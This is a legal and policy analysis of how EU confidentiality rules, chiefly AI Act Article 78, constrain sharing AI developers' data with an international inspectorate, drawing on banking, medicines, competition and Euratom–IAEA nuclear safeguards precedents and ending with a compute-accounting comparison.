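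A more reliable solution is to make ensuring compliance with the treaty part of the regulator's job. Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty requires the Commission to ensure compliance with safeguards commitments that Euratom has made to other states and international organisations. Using data collected under this duty to support the international check is therefore not a change of purpose. The AI Act has no equivalent article, and the Parliament and the Council would have to add one.

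### Deletion

The duty to delete has no fixed date. The Commission can argue that it needs a document for as long as it could still fine the developer, which is five years from the conduct in question or, if the conduct continues, from the day it stops. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. If a developer gave a false answer in March 2027 and the Commission sent another request about it in 2030, the Commission could keep the evidence until 2035, or until March 2037 if it took further steps.

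That argument no longer holds once the office is satisfied that the developer has done nothing wrong, because the office's purpose is then complete and it should delete the data. The office will therefore tend to delete the files of firms it has cleared first. An inspectorate looking for the office's mistakes would want those files, but might find only a letter closing the matter.

Some records would survive elsewhere. A developer from outside the Union must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale. This copy would preserve the declared amount of computing but not the logs that could prove it. The AI Office has a new power to order firms to retain data, but it applies only to the finished products under the Office's supervision. Article 78 also refers to other "applicable Union or national law", which might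 let the Commission keep some documents under its archive rules, but that phrase is not a sound basis for an inspection regime. An agreement on AI would need its own retention period, in force before the data exist.

### Whether Article 78 shields the firms

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci argues that Article 78 favours companies, because regulators may disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while a firm can obstruct them merely by asserting that something is secret. He would require firms to show the harm that disclosure would do, and give them 30 days to substantiate their claims. In support, he cites a 2025 Court of Justice ruling against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company that would not explain its method to a person whose credit it had assessed. The court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information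 to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

Part of this charge rests on a misreading. In the adopted text, "strictly necessary" applies to what authorities may request, not to disclosure. Gauci also quotes a phrase about not hindering enforcement that does not appear in the text. EU law has long denied firms the defence that worries him. In 1994, in a case about a Dutch electricity company that would not hand over a gas contract, the Court of Justice held that a firm cannot rely on business secrecy against a decision ordering it to produce a document to the Commission, according to the headnote on Lexploria, a legal database. The 2026 regulation also gives the Commission something like his deadline, though only in proceedings for fines. Springlex's *Article 63 Confidentiality* (2024) shows that the EU's law on the security of connected products has a nearly identical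 clause, so the wording is not a special favour to AI companies.

Gauci's argument is stronger for everyone outside the AI Office. Article 78 does little to keep confidential information from the office, but it keeps that information inside the office, where researchers, the public and an inspectorate cannot use it to judge whether the office is doing its job.

Defenders of secrecy reply that firms would otherwise tell the regulator less. The act's preamble presents confidentiality as the basis for "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. According to a press commentary on the Austrian consumer case, republished by vLex, companies hand over business secrets on the understanding that the Commission will not pass them on. Neither source gives evidence of how much firms would withhold without that assurance. The argument is also not very strong for formal requests, because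 a firm that refuses to answer risks a fine whether or not it trusts the office.

The case for confidentiality is stronger for information the office does not know to ask for. A developer that notices a weakness in its own safeguards can describe it frankly in an informal talk or wait for a question that may never come. This is a practical concern, since the Commission learned of some of the summer's incidents from the press. If developers expected every candid remark to reach an inspectorate staffed by nationals of rival powers, they would probably make fewer of them, and both the AI Office and the inspectorate would lose information. An agreement could, however, require firms to declare total computing and chip counts in a fixed form, and would then depend much less on their willingness to talk.

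## When EU law lets firm data leave the Union

Article 78 of the AI Act keeps developers' secrets among the authorities that apply the act, with one exception. Its fifth paragraph, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the Union) when the exchange is necessary and follows the relevant international and trade agreements. The two sides must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. An inspectorate that wanted the AI Office's file on a developer would have to meet these terms or persuade the Union to change them.

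### Necessity and the confidentiality arrangement

The paragraph is only a permission. A foreign authority that met every condition would still have no right to a file.

The text doesn't specify what the exchange must be necessary for. Presumably it must help to enforce the AI Act, since the Commission obtains the data for that purpose. If a model had helped someone break into hospital networks in Lyon and Leeds, the Commission and a British regulator could both do their jobs better by comparing evidence. It would be harder to justify sending an inspectorate the compute records of a developer that had fully complied with the act, because that would do nothing to enforce it.

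The AI Act is also vague about the arrangement. An "arrangement" usually means letters or a memorandum that neither side can enforce in court, yet this one must guarantee confidentiality. The act gives no one the formal task of deciding whether the protection is adequate, so the Commission would judge its partner itself. EU data protection law has a procedure for a similar question. The Commission adopts a decision that a country protects personal data adequately, and the Court of Justice can annul it, as it did with two decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020.

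Neither the Commission nor any member state appears to have announced an arrangement under Article 78(5) by early December 2026. The AI Office had held its powers over model developers for only four months, so there had been little time to negotiate one.

### Source code in trade agreements

The condition about trade agreements matters mainly for source code, because many recent agreements bar each side from requiring the other's firms to hand it over. Article 207 of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, which the EU and the United Kingdom signed in December 2020, is a typical example. Neither side may require the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software that a person or company from the other side owns.

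The article still lets courts and competition authorities demand code, as well as regulators acting under rules that protect the public safety of users online, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The agreement's general exceptions, for matters such as public security and health, also apply. Firms may share code voluntarily on commercial terms.

If a British developer refused to show its source code during a model evaluation, the Commission would probably invoke the exception for online safety. That exception would work well for a chatbot that harms its users, but less well for a model that might help a user attack a power grid, because the victims would not be users. For such a model, the Commission would have to rely on the general exceptions.

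Article 207 limits what a government may require from a firm. It does not cover what a regulator later does with code it lawfully obtained, so it does not forbid onward transfer as such. However, a regulator that relied on the online safety exception would have to keep the code safe, and Britain could complain if the Commission sent the code to a body with weaker protection.

Source code normally means the instructions that programmers write, so a source code clause probably doesn't cover a model's weights, and it certainly doesn't cover chip counts or total operations. Neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, has a trade agreement with the Union that contains such a clause. In 2023 the US government withdrew its support for a similar rule in talks at the World Trade Organization. Source code clauses would therefore be a minor obstacle for an inspectorate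 that measured the size of training runs.

### Whether an international organisation can qualify

The recipient is a much bigger problem, because on a literal reading an international inspectorate is not a regulatory authority of a third country. It belongs to many countries, probably including EU members, and it verifies what states do instead of regulating firms.

The rest of the act supports this reading. Article 2(4), which exempts some foreign users of AI in police and judicial cooperation, lists public authorities in third countries and international organisations separately. The Parliament and the Council evidently knew the difference, and they mentioned only third-country authorities in Article 78(5). Recital 167, in the European Commission's copy, explains the secrecy rules by the need for cooperation at "Union and national level" and mentions no wider cooperation.

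The word "regulatory" excludes other candidates too. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, only Britain's AI Security Institute had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model directly. The institute is a research body inside a government department and has no regulatory powers. A lawyer who reads the word strictly could therefore object to sending it a developer's file, although few foreign bodies would understand the file better.

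The best contrary argument starts from the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which governs checks on products and which the AI Act applies to finished AI systems. Its Article 35 allows the Commission to exchange market surveillance information with foreign regulators or international organisations under agreements that the Union has concluded. Article 37 likewise presupposes cooperation agreements "with third countries and with international organisations", and requires them to let EU auditors check how money is spent under them (EUR-Lex, 2024, consolidated text). Article 78(4) of the AI Act leaves existing rights to exchange information intact. A lawyer could therefore argue that the Commission already had a right to deal with international organisations and that Article 78(5) merely adds a second route for foreign regulators.

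The purpose of the rule supports the same reading. If the Commission may share a trade secret with a single foreign government, it seems odd to forbid it to share one with an organisation whose staff have an equally strict duty of secrecy and no national industry to favour.

The appeal to purpose is respectable, but it would help an inspectorate little. The Market Surveillance Regulation covers products, whereas the most important files concern models, and the AI Office obtains them under its separate powers over developers. For finished products, the new Article 75a(8) limits the use of the data to the purposes of the AI Act. Article 35 also requires an agreement concluded by the Union, so a treaty would be needed even if the argument succeeded. The argument is weak against a text that lists who may receive the data, particularly when an official who wrongly relies on it may have broken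 the duty of professional secrecy.

States could try to avoid the question by designing the inspectorate as a joint committee of national regulators, each of which would receive the data in its own right. Article 78(5) allows multilateral arrangements, so one text could cover all the members. But a dozen governments would then hold the secrets of a French or American developer, which is the outcome firms fear, and the inspectors would answer to the states they were meant to check.

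### EU laws that name international bodies

The Parliament and the Council have settled the same question differently elsewhere. The table compares four provisions.

| Provision | Who outside the Union may receive confidential data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 78(5) | Regulatory authorities of third countries | Necessity; conformity with international and trade agreements; an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality |
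| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 63(4) | Relevant authorities of third countries | Necessity; an arrangement that guarantees adequate protection |
| REACH, Article 120 | Governments and national authorities of third countries, and international organisations | An agreement with the Union on cooperation over chemicals law; protection as both sides have agreed |
| Capital Requirements Directive, Article 58a | Four named international bodies | A precise request; strict necessity for the body's own task; equivalent secrecy; limits on what may leave the supervisor's premises |

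The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products, is the EU law most similar to the AI Act. In Springlex's copy, it omits the condition about trade agreements and uses "relevant authorities" where the AI Act has "regulatory authorities". Britain's AI Security Institute could more easily qualify as a relevant authority, but an international organisation still could not. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter, however, about information that market surveillance authorities share in confidence, which nobody may disclose without the prior agreement of the authority that supplied it. The AI Act requires only prior consultation, and only for certain systems that police, border and asylum authorities use.

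REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, mentions international organisations, which Article 78(5) of the AI Act does not. *Article 120 Cooperation with third countries and international organisations* (2018), as published on the British government's legislation site, lets the EU's chemicals agency disclose information it has received to an international organisation if an agreement between the Union and that organisation provides for it. The agreement must concern cooperation on chemicals legislation. A similar clause in the AI Act would therefore have to allow for a treaty whose rules differ from the act's, such as one that limits the size of training runs.

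The provision for banks is the most useful model. According to Better Regulation, it has been in the Capital Requirements Directive since 27 June 2019. *Article 58a Transmission of information to international bodies* lists the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the Bank for International Settlements (which serves central banks) and the Financial Stability Board (which monitors risks to the world's financial system). Each body may receive data only for a specified task. For the IMF and the World Bank, that task is jointly assessing countries' financial sectors.

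The body must make an explicit request, justify it by a task in its mandate, and specify the nature, scope and format of the information it requires. The data must be strictly necessary for that task. Only people who work directly on the task may see the data, and their duty of secrecy must be at least equal to that of the bank supervisors. Even then, supervisors may transmit only aggregate or anonymised information, and may share anything more detailed only on their own premises.

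The AI Office might object to sharing confidential data with an inspectorate that assesses the Office's own work. EU law already allows this kind of sharing in banking. Under Article 58a, supervisors can give confidential data to the IMF and the World Bank for assessments that cover, among other things, how well a country supervises its banks.

Aggregation would help much less with AI than with banking, because there are thousands of banks and only a handful of leading developers. Suppose the AI Office reported that the three largest training runs had used 9 × 10^26 operations between them, and that an agreement set a limit of 4 × 10^26 per run. That total could come from three runs of 3 × 10^26, which would all respect the limit, or from runs of 5, 2 and 2 × 10^26, the first of which would break it. Each developer could also subtract its own figure and learn what the other two had used together.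 Removing the names would not help much either, since people in the industry would often recognise a run by its size. An inspectorate working under a copy of Article 58a would therefore have to do most of its reading in the AI Office's building.

Naming the recipient also avoids arguments about what counts as an international organisation. The Financial Stability Board has no founding treaty and is an association under Swiss law, but Article 58a covers it by name. This could matter soon, because Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter by civil society groups that Uuk describes asks the EU to back it. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney chaired before he became Canada's prime minister. Virkkunen has also said that Brussels is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and neither the G7 nor the G20 is an organisation.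 A body that grew out of either might have no clear legal status, and even a clause like the one in REACH might not cover it.

### Medicines

Drug regulators have gone furthest in sharing firms' confidential data across borders. The European Medicines Agency, the Commission's health department and the World Health Organization (WHO) have had a confidentiality arrangement since 1 September 2015. *EC, EU and WHO share 'need to know' private drug data* (Barry, 2015) reports that it covers drug candidates as well as medicines already on sale. The European Medicines Agency's *World Health Organization (WHO)* lists what the parties may share, including side-effect reports, information from companies' applications and factory inspection data.

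This is the clearest case of the Commission sharing confidential firm data with an international organisation, and it did so without a treaty. It may be a limited precedent for AI, however. EU medicines law expressly provides for cooperation with the WHO on medicines for markets outside the Union, while the AI Act mentions no comparable partner. The WHO and the European agency also do the same kind of work, judging whether medicines are safe and effective. A drug company may gain from the exchange by reaching more patients sooner, whereas a developer whose compute records go to an inspectorate gains at most some assurance that its rivals are under the same scrutiny.

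The arrangement with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took much longer to develop. The two sides had exchanged confidential information since 2003, but the FDA used to redact trade secrets, according to Pink Sheet, a drug industry trade publication. It stopped only with a new commitment in 2017, even though the two regulators trusted each other. Under American law, the head of the FDA first had to certify that the European bodies had the authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets, and a new inspectorate would not yet have demonstrated that ability.

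The two sides make different promises. The FDA promises, in the text it publishes, not to disclose European information to the public without written authorisation from the owner or a statement from the European side that the information is no longer secret. The Europeans cannot promise as much because the public has a right to see EU documents. According to the matching FDA page, they promise to rely in good faith on the exceptions to that right when someone asks for American files, unless the company has agreed to disclosure or the US government has declared a relevant public health emergency. Each side must warn the other if a court or legislature tries to obtain the information, although the Europeans may withhold the warning if it would harm the proceedings.

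Medicines regulation also offers a small working example of onward transfer through a regional regulator. American data can pass from the FDA to the European Medicines Agency and then to national regulators. The Europeans agreed not to pass trade secrets to a national regulator unless it had its own arrangement with the FDA. When Britain was still in the Union, its medicines regulator signed a commitment, published by the FDA (2017), to protect American information received through the European agency as if the FDA had sent it directly. Each regulator in the chain had therefore made a commitment to the original source. An AI arrangement could borrow this rule and make the inspectorate answerable to whoever first supplied the data, as well as to the AI Office.

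None of these texts is legally binding. The FDA and the European bodies record that they do not intend to create rights or obligations under international law. If an official broke the promise, the main penalty would be that the other side stopped sharing. That is a real deterrent between two drug regulators that need each other every week, but it would be a weaker one for an inspectorate if some of its member states wanted the exchange to end.

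### Competition

Competition authorities exchange evidence that can lead to fines, so firms have more reason to resist. Under the EU's 1991 agreement with the United States, the two sides notify each other of cases and coordinate their work, but neither has to hand over information that its own law protects. They therefore rely on waivers, in which a firm allows the authorities to discuss its documents. A company that needs merger approval from both usually signs because that speeds up the decision. A cartel member has little reason to sign unless it has already confessed to both in the hope of leniency.

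Under the agreement that the EU and Switzerland signed in 2013, their competition authorities may send each other evidence without the firm's consent when they are investigating the same or related conduct. The receiving authority may use the evidence only for the purpose set out in the request and under its own competition law, and may not use it to punish individuals. Sharing information from a firm that sought leniency or settled its case still requires the firm's express consent, because firms would otherwise stop confessing.

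An inspectorate could adopt most of these rules. The special protection for leniency would suit a developer that reports its own safety incidents, which might otherwise be discouraged from reporting frankly. But the condition of a parallel investigation would not suit an inspectorate, which has to check firms that nobody suspects. The Union could accept the Swiss agreement partly because the two authorities enforce very similar laws.

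### Four ways to close the gap

The quickest route is to ask the firm. A developer can agree that the AI Office may pass its business secrets to an inspectorate, as merging companies do, or it can send them itself. Neither requires a change in the law. But a firm can give up only its own secrets, so its consent would not cover information about its customers or its cloud supplier, or the public interests that Article 78 also protects. The firm may also not be free to agree. According to Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*, a Bulgarian report from June 2026, sources cited by CNBC said that Anthropic had told Brussels it needed Washington's permission to share Mythos. The sources added that the US administration generally opposed giving the model to foreign governments.

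Consent is also least likely when an inspectorate needs it most, because a developer that has broken an agreed limit will refuse or take months to answer. An inspectorate could treat a refusal as a reason to investigate further, but only if it could do so without the developer's consent.

An administrative arrangement, like the ones for medicines, can settle which officials receive the data, how they store them, what they do after a leak and how they mark secret documents. For a foreign regulator, it would also meet the last condition of Article 78(5). But it cannot add a recipient to the list, because the Commission cannot change a law by signing a memorandum. An arrangement with an international inspectorate could therefore cover only public or harmless information and whatever firms had agreed to share.

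The Commission cannot always sign such texts on its own. In 1994 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act concluding the 1991 competition agreement with the United States, because the text was binding and only the Council could conclude a binding agreement. The Council and the Commission had to approve it again the following year. In 2016 the court annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding memorandum with Switzerland on Swiss payments to newer member states, because the Commission had not obtained the Council's approval. The Commission could probably still agree to ordinary technical cooperation with an inspectorate on its own. A memorandum that committed Europe to a new system for checking AI developers would look like a political choice, and the Commission would probably need the Council's agreement to sign it.

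The third route is an amendment to Article 78. The Parliament and the Council could add a paragraph modelled on Article 58a, naming the inspectorate, its task and the conditions for each request. They would probably have to change other articles too. If the inspectorate wanted chip counts, the AI Office would need a wider power to ask for them than Article 91 gives it. Article 75a(8) would need an exception for data about finished products. The process need not be slow, since the Parliament and the Council passed the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act less than eight months after the Commission proposed them.

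An amendment could authorise the Commission to send data and oblige it to answer proper requests within a deadline. It could not oblige the inspectorate to keep the data secret, since the Union cannot legislate for an organisation outside it. It also could not secure anything in return from other countries. European developers would object, with reason, if their files went to inspectors who received nothing comparable from the United States or China. The amendment would also have to respect the treaty duty of professional secrecy and firms' fundamental rights, so the conditions in Article 58a are worth copying closely.

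A treaty can do all of this, but it takes time to conclude. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council authorises the negotiations and gives instructions to the negotiator, normally the Commission in a field like this one. The Council then approves the signature. It would need the Parliament's consent before concluding an agreement on an AI inspectorate, because the agreement would set up an institution for cooperation and cover a field in which the two legislate jointly, and either is enough to require consent.

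An international agreement concluded by the EU binds its institutions and member states and prevails over ordinary EU laws such as the AI Act. It can name the inspectorate as a recipient, set deadlines, bind the inspectorate's staff to secrecy and require other governments to supply the same data. It can also make checking compliance part of the Commission's job, as the Euratom Treaty did for nuclear commitments, and so identify the task for which a transfer is necessary.

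An international agreement cannot override the EU's founding treaties, and the Court of Justice can review it before it takes effect. In 2014 the Parliament asked the court to review an agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada. In 2017 the court ruled that the Union could not conclude the agreement as it stood, partly because its rules on keeping the data and passing them on were too loose. That case concerned personal data, but a developer's lawyers would still study the ruling closely.

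National governments will also have to ratify the treaty if it covers military AI or other matters that the EU's treaties leave to its members, and a single parliament among the 27 could then hold it up. States could shorten the process by limiting the agreement to commercial developers, but a government could then hide a training run by placing it outside the commercial sector. Because a treaty works mainly between governments, the Union would probably still have to amend the AI Act to make a firm in Paris or Dublin answer new questions and to fine it if it lied.

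## How Euratom passes operators' data to the IAEA

Nuclear safeguards already rest on the kind of treaty an AI inspectorate would need. Every month, Euratom collects data from the companies that handle uranium and plutonium in the European Union, checks it and sends part of it to the IAEA. A Protocol to the 1973 safeguards agreement divides the work between them. According to the IAEA, the agreement took effect on 21 February 1977. It now covers every EU member except France, which has nuclear weapons and a separate agreement.

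### From the plant to Vienna

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) requires a company to send a first description of a new plant once it has settled the main features of the design, and a complete one at least 200 days before the first nuclear material is due. Under Article 2 of the Protocol, Euratom gathers the information the IAEA needs with a questionnaire that the two bodies have agreed, so one set of answers can serve both.

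Euratom and the IAEA use the description to divide the plant into material balance areas. An area can be a whole plant or a single workshop, as long as someone can measure everything that enters and leaves it and count what is inside.

For each area, the operator keeps two sets of records. The accounting records list the batches of material, their weights and their movements. The operating records show how the operator arrived at those figures, including tank and instrument calibrations, sampling results and estimates of measurement error. Within 15 days of the end of each month, the operator sends Euratom an inventory change report on every batch that entered or left. If Euratom asks for an explanation, the operator normally has three weeks to give one.

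Euratom then builds central accounts from all the operators' reports and analyses them, as Article 6 of the Protocol requires. When a German plant ships fuel to a Belgian one, Euratom has both companies' figures for the same batch and can compare them. Under Articles 7 and 8, it sends the IAEA:

- monthly inventory change reports;
- a material balance report after each stocktaking, which compares what the area should contain with what the operator found;
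- a physical inventory listing, which names every batch found.

The time limits are in the Subsidiary Arrangements, detailed rules that Euratom and the IAEA can change without amending the treaty. The European Commission's *Draft Council Decision approving the "Subsidiary Arrangements"* (1979) contains the version for Britain, which was then a member of Euratom. That version gave Euratom 60 days from the end of the month in which a change occurred to send the IAEA its inventory change report. If that limit applied today, Euratom would learn of a 1 March shipment by 15 April and the IAEA by 30 May, and an AI developer could finish a large training run in that time.

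Every six months, the IAEA in turn uses the reports it has received to send Euratom a statement of what each area should contain, which helps to reveal missing or incorrect reports. It also tells Euratom its inspection results and conclusions.

### A small material balance

A fuel plant that starts a period with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg should have 1,000 + 200 − 150 = 1,050 kg according to its records. If the next stocktaking finds 1,049 kg, the 1 kg difference is called material unaccounted for.

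A shortfall of 1 kg need not mean theft, because measurements have errors. If each of the four figures has an independent standard error of 0.1 per cent, the errors are about 1.0, 0.2, 0.15 and 1.05 kg. The error in the balance is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.5 kg, so a 1 kg shortfall is well within it. Under Article 30 of the IAEA agreement, the technical conclusion of the agency's work is a statement, for each area, of the amount unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy.

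A thief could exploit this uncertainty by removing a little at a time. But if the same plant came up 1 kg short in twelve such periods in a row, the total would be 12 kg, with an error of only about 2 kg. The error grows slowly because the stocktaking that closes one period also opens the next, so errors in the intermediate stocktakings cancel out. A badly calibrated scale would give the same error every time, which is one reason inspectors want to see the calibration data.

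The table shows where the information in this example goes.

| Information | Operator | Euratom | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches received (200 kg) and shipped (150 kg) | Keeps the accounting records | Receives a report every month | Receives a report from Euratom every month |
| Batches found (1,049 kg) and the missing 1 kg | Takes stock and reports | Receives the listing and the balance | Receives both from Euratom |
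| Calibrations, sampling results and other operating records | Keeps them at the plant | Inspectors can read them; Euratom can ask for copies if it gives reasons | Inspectors can examine them |
| Layout of the plant and flow of material | Declares them | Holds the declaration | Receives what it needs for safeguards |
| Temperatures, additives and other details of how the plant makes its fuel | Keeps them | The regular reports do not ask for them | The regular reports do not ask for them |

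The separation is incomplete. The monthly reports to the IAEA come with short notes that use operating data to explain the reported changes and that describe the plant's planned work, particularly its next stocktaking. A competitor would like to know those plans, although they reveal much less than the fuel recipe would.

### The minimum amount of information

The minimum-information rule in Article 8(b) of the IAEA agreement is a little more specific about plants, limiting information to what the agency needs to safeguard the material in them. This wording alone would settle few disputes, since an inspector and a company lawyer would seldom agree on what is necessary. The agreed questionnaire and report forms list the information required, so the two sides can argue about the list in advance instead of at the plant.

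Article 69 lets the IAEA ask Euratom to expand on or clarify any report, as far as this is relevant to safeguards. For example, it could use the article to ask why a 50 kg batch arrived weighing 49.8 kg, but not what the company paid for it.

The agreement also allows a secret process to be kept from inspectors without leaving a gap in the material accounts. Under Article 46, Euratom or a state can request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. For example, if a company has its own method of pressing uranium powder into pellets, inspectors can measure the powder that enters the workshop and the pellets and scrap that leave it, without having to watch the press. Someone must still be able to establish how much uranium is inside when necessary, so the company may have to empty the machine from time to time.

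The minimum can be so small because a weight reveals little about how a company works. The agreement provides separately for the more sensitive plant designs, which the IAEA can examine on Euratom's premises.

### How the IAEA checks Euratom's findings

Article 14 of the Protocol requires IAEA inspectors to do their routine work by observing Euratom's inspectors wherever this is enough, although the IAEA must also make its own measurements. An inspector who only watches a colleague weigh a drum has to trust the colleague's scale and choice of drum.

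The Protocol first covers how drums are chosen. Before an inspection, Euratom tells the IAEA the number, type and contents of the items it will inspect, and the IAEA uses this to decide whether to attend. The two bodies agree in advance how to pick random samples. Suppose a store holds 400 drums and somebody has emptied ten of them. If inspectors open 60 drums at random, they have about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one empty drum. If the operator knows beforehand which 60 they will open, it can make sure those are all full.

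IAEA inspectors may observe the calibration of the scale, obtain duplicate samples and arrange to use their own equipment. They may also stop observing and do a job themselves if this is essential and urgent, they could not have foreseen the need, and the inspection would otherwise fail. Afterwards, Euratom sends the IAEA its working papers from the inspections that IAEA staff attended and inspection reports for the others.

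Euratom's performance affects how often the IAEA inspects. Under Article 81, the agency must consider, among other things, how promptly Euratom reports, whether its reports agree with the IAEA's measurements, and how far operators are independent of Euratom's system. Companies therefore have a reason to want a good regional regulator, because it spares them some IAEA inspections.

The agreement also caps the routine inspections at each plant, based on how much nuclear material the plant has in "effective kilograms", a unit that weights material by its strategic importance. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. Uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more counts as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so 1,000 kg enriched to 4 per cent counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6. A plant with up to five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. For larger plants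 that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is generally 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the amount in effective kilograms and a person-day is one inspector's visit of up to eight hours. A plant with 1,000 kg of plutonium could receive up to about 950 person-days of inspection a year.

All of this tests what operators have declared. If a company never entered a drum in its books, the drum will not be on Euratom's list, and no random sample from that list can include it.

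### The dispute over duplicate work

European governments had pressed for this division of labour. When they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they declared that any agreement with the IAEA must leave the rights and obligations of Euratom and its members unaffected. The IAEA had to assure the rest of the world that it was not simply accepting what Europe reported.

Observation was soon not enough for the most sensitive plants. In September 1977, seven months after the agreement took effect, the Council approved "joint teams" of Euratom and IAEA inspectors. The 1979 draft for Britain provided for them at plants that enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or use significant quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Each team worked from the same papers, divided the tasks among its members and gave both bodies identical copies of all the data. Each body then drew its own conclusion.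 Neither side commanded the other, but requests to the operator normally went through the Euratom inspector.

The European Commission described the compromises behind these arrangements as "delicate" and the result of "lengthy and difficult discussions". It was so anxious not to reopen them that it wrote new inspection rules for Britain instead of updating those for the other members. The older rules, from 1971 and 1972, called for regular review, but nobody had revised them.

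Joint teams gave the IAEA good information but saved little labour. For a hypothetical plant reprocessing fuel from fast reactors, the British draft allowed 670 person-days a year for Euratom and 630 for the IAEA. Each body paid for nearly a full inspectorate, and the operator had to accommodate both.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked at the IAEA, write in *Safeguards in the European Union* that the agency took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries in 1990. They assume that Euratom took at least as many, although about 300 in total would have been enough. The two bodies were also developing separate video surveillance systems.

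In April 1992 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner responsible for Euratom, signed the New Partnership Approach. It replaced observation and joint teams with the principle of "one job, one person". One inspector from either body could do a task that had previously required one from each, and quality checks allowed the other body to rely on the result. The IAEA and Euratom would also share laboratories, equipment and training.

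For an ordinary reactor, for example, Euratom and the IAEA agreed on one full stocktaking check and three shorter inspections a year, which either body could carry out or the two could share. Euratom staff could install and remove the sealed cameras, and devices fitted to the cameras recorded where they had been. Staff from both bodies reviewed the pictures together in Luxembourg.

Blix told the IAEA's Board in June 1992 that delegating the agency's tasks to its partners "would not be acceptable". He wanted the IAEA to have guaranteed access to all necessary information under the partnership, so that it could still reach its own conclusions.

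IAEA inspections at one German uranium fuel plant fell from 450 to 65 person-days a year. At a plant making fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium, they fell from about 410 to 290 by 1993, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected further cuts once equipment could replace some visits. The total for the states covered by the agreement fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Two large plants had also closed, so the partnership accounts for only part of this drop, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not separate the two effects. The IAEA moved some of the effort it saved to the new states of the former Soviet Union.

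In November 1993, a year and a half after the signing, the British minister Tim Eggar told Parliament that negotiations on the partnership were still under way (Hansard, 1993).

### What has changed since

In 1991, while Euratom and the IAEA were arguing about who should count declared material, inspectors in Iraq discovered an undeclared weapons programme. Better accounting of known stocks would not have revealed it. The EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999), which took effect in 2004, therefore requires Europe to send the IAEA much more than material accounts.

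The Additional Protocol divides the new reporting between governments and Euratom. Governments report on nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, exports of specialised equipment, and plans for the next ten years. Euratom reports on uranium mines, raw uranium and thorium, and material that the IAEA has exempted from safeguards. Both describe the buildings on nuclear sites and report on certain waste. A government may ask the Commission to take over some of its reporting, and must tell the other parties by letter.

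An AI inspectorate would probably need a similar second channel, because national authorities are more likely than the AI Office to know about chip imports, new data centres and their power connections.

The Additional Protocol also gives the IAEA access to more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, but forbids it to check the new information "mechanistically or systematically". Article 14 requires governments to permit and protect transmissions, including automatic ones, from the IAEA's cameras, seals and measuring devices to its headquarters or regional offices. Such transmissions must take account of commercial secrets. They make the IAEA more independent, because readings can go from the plant to Vienna without passing through the operator's books or Euratom's central accounts.

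The rules for operators changed more slowly. An evaluation completed in 2022 found that technical progress had gradually made the 2005 Euratom regulation less effective, according to the European Commission's proposal to replace it. The new regulation entered into force on 6 July 2025. It requires electronic reporting and sets lighter requirements for plants whose material is of little use for weapons. According to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of legislation kept by Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, the new forms for describing plants apply from 16 December 2025 and the new accounting forms from 16 October 2028. In December 2026, operators therefore still report their uranium on the old forms.

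The basic division of work remains the same. IAEA inspectors made just over 3,000 inspections at some 1,300 sites worldwide in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). That total does not show Euratom's share, and it cannot be compared with the person-days of the 1990s, because one inspection may take several person-days. The European Commission has since become a partner in COMPASS, an IAEA programme that helps countries build up their own safeguards authorities, according to the EU's response to the agency's safeguards report for 2025.

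### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because the data are quantities of material in fixed units. Euratom reports plutonium and enriched uranium in grams and natural uranium in kilograms. A laboratory in another country can repeat the measurements. Apart from small, predictable losses in reactors, material that enters an area must either leave it or still be there.

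Safety test results for AI models, unlike quantities of uranium, have no standard unit, and two competent evaluators can disagree about what a result means. A fuel plant that ships 150 kg of uranium has 150 kg less in stock, but a developer that sends its model weights to another company still has them, so no balance would reveal the transfer.

Compute data are more like uranium data and can be accounted for in a similar way. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The developer reports 5 million for training, 1.7 million for serving customers and 0.3 million for repairs and idle time, which leaves 0.2 million unaccounted for. An inspector can count the chips but cannot go back and measure last month's chip-hours, whereas an inspector who doubts the 1,049 kg at the fuel plant can weigh the drums again.

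The account could also balance and still be wrong. If the developer recorded a million hours of secret training as customer service, the total would still come to 7 million. A nuclear operator could similarly fill a drum with sand and label it uranium, but a measurement would expose that. To catch the developer's false entry, an inspectorate would need evidence of what the chips were doing, which is far more sensitive than the number of chips.

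Even honest developers could report different computing totals for similar work. One might include failed runs and the computing used to generate training data, while another might count only the final run. An agreement could prevent this by defining what counts toward the total, as the nuclear agreement defines its units.

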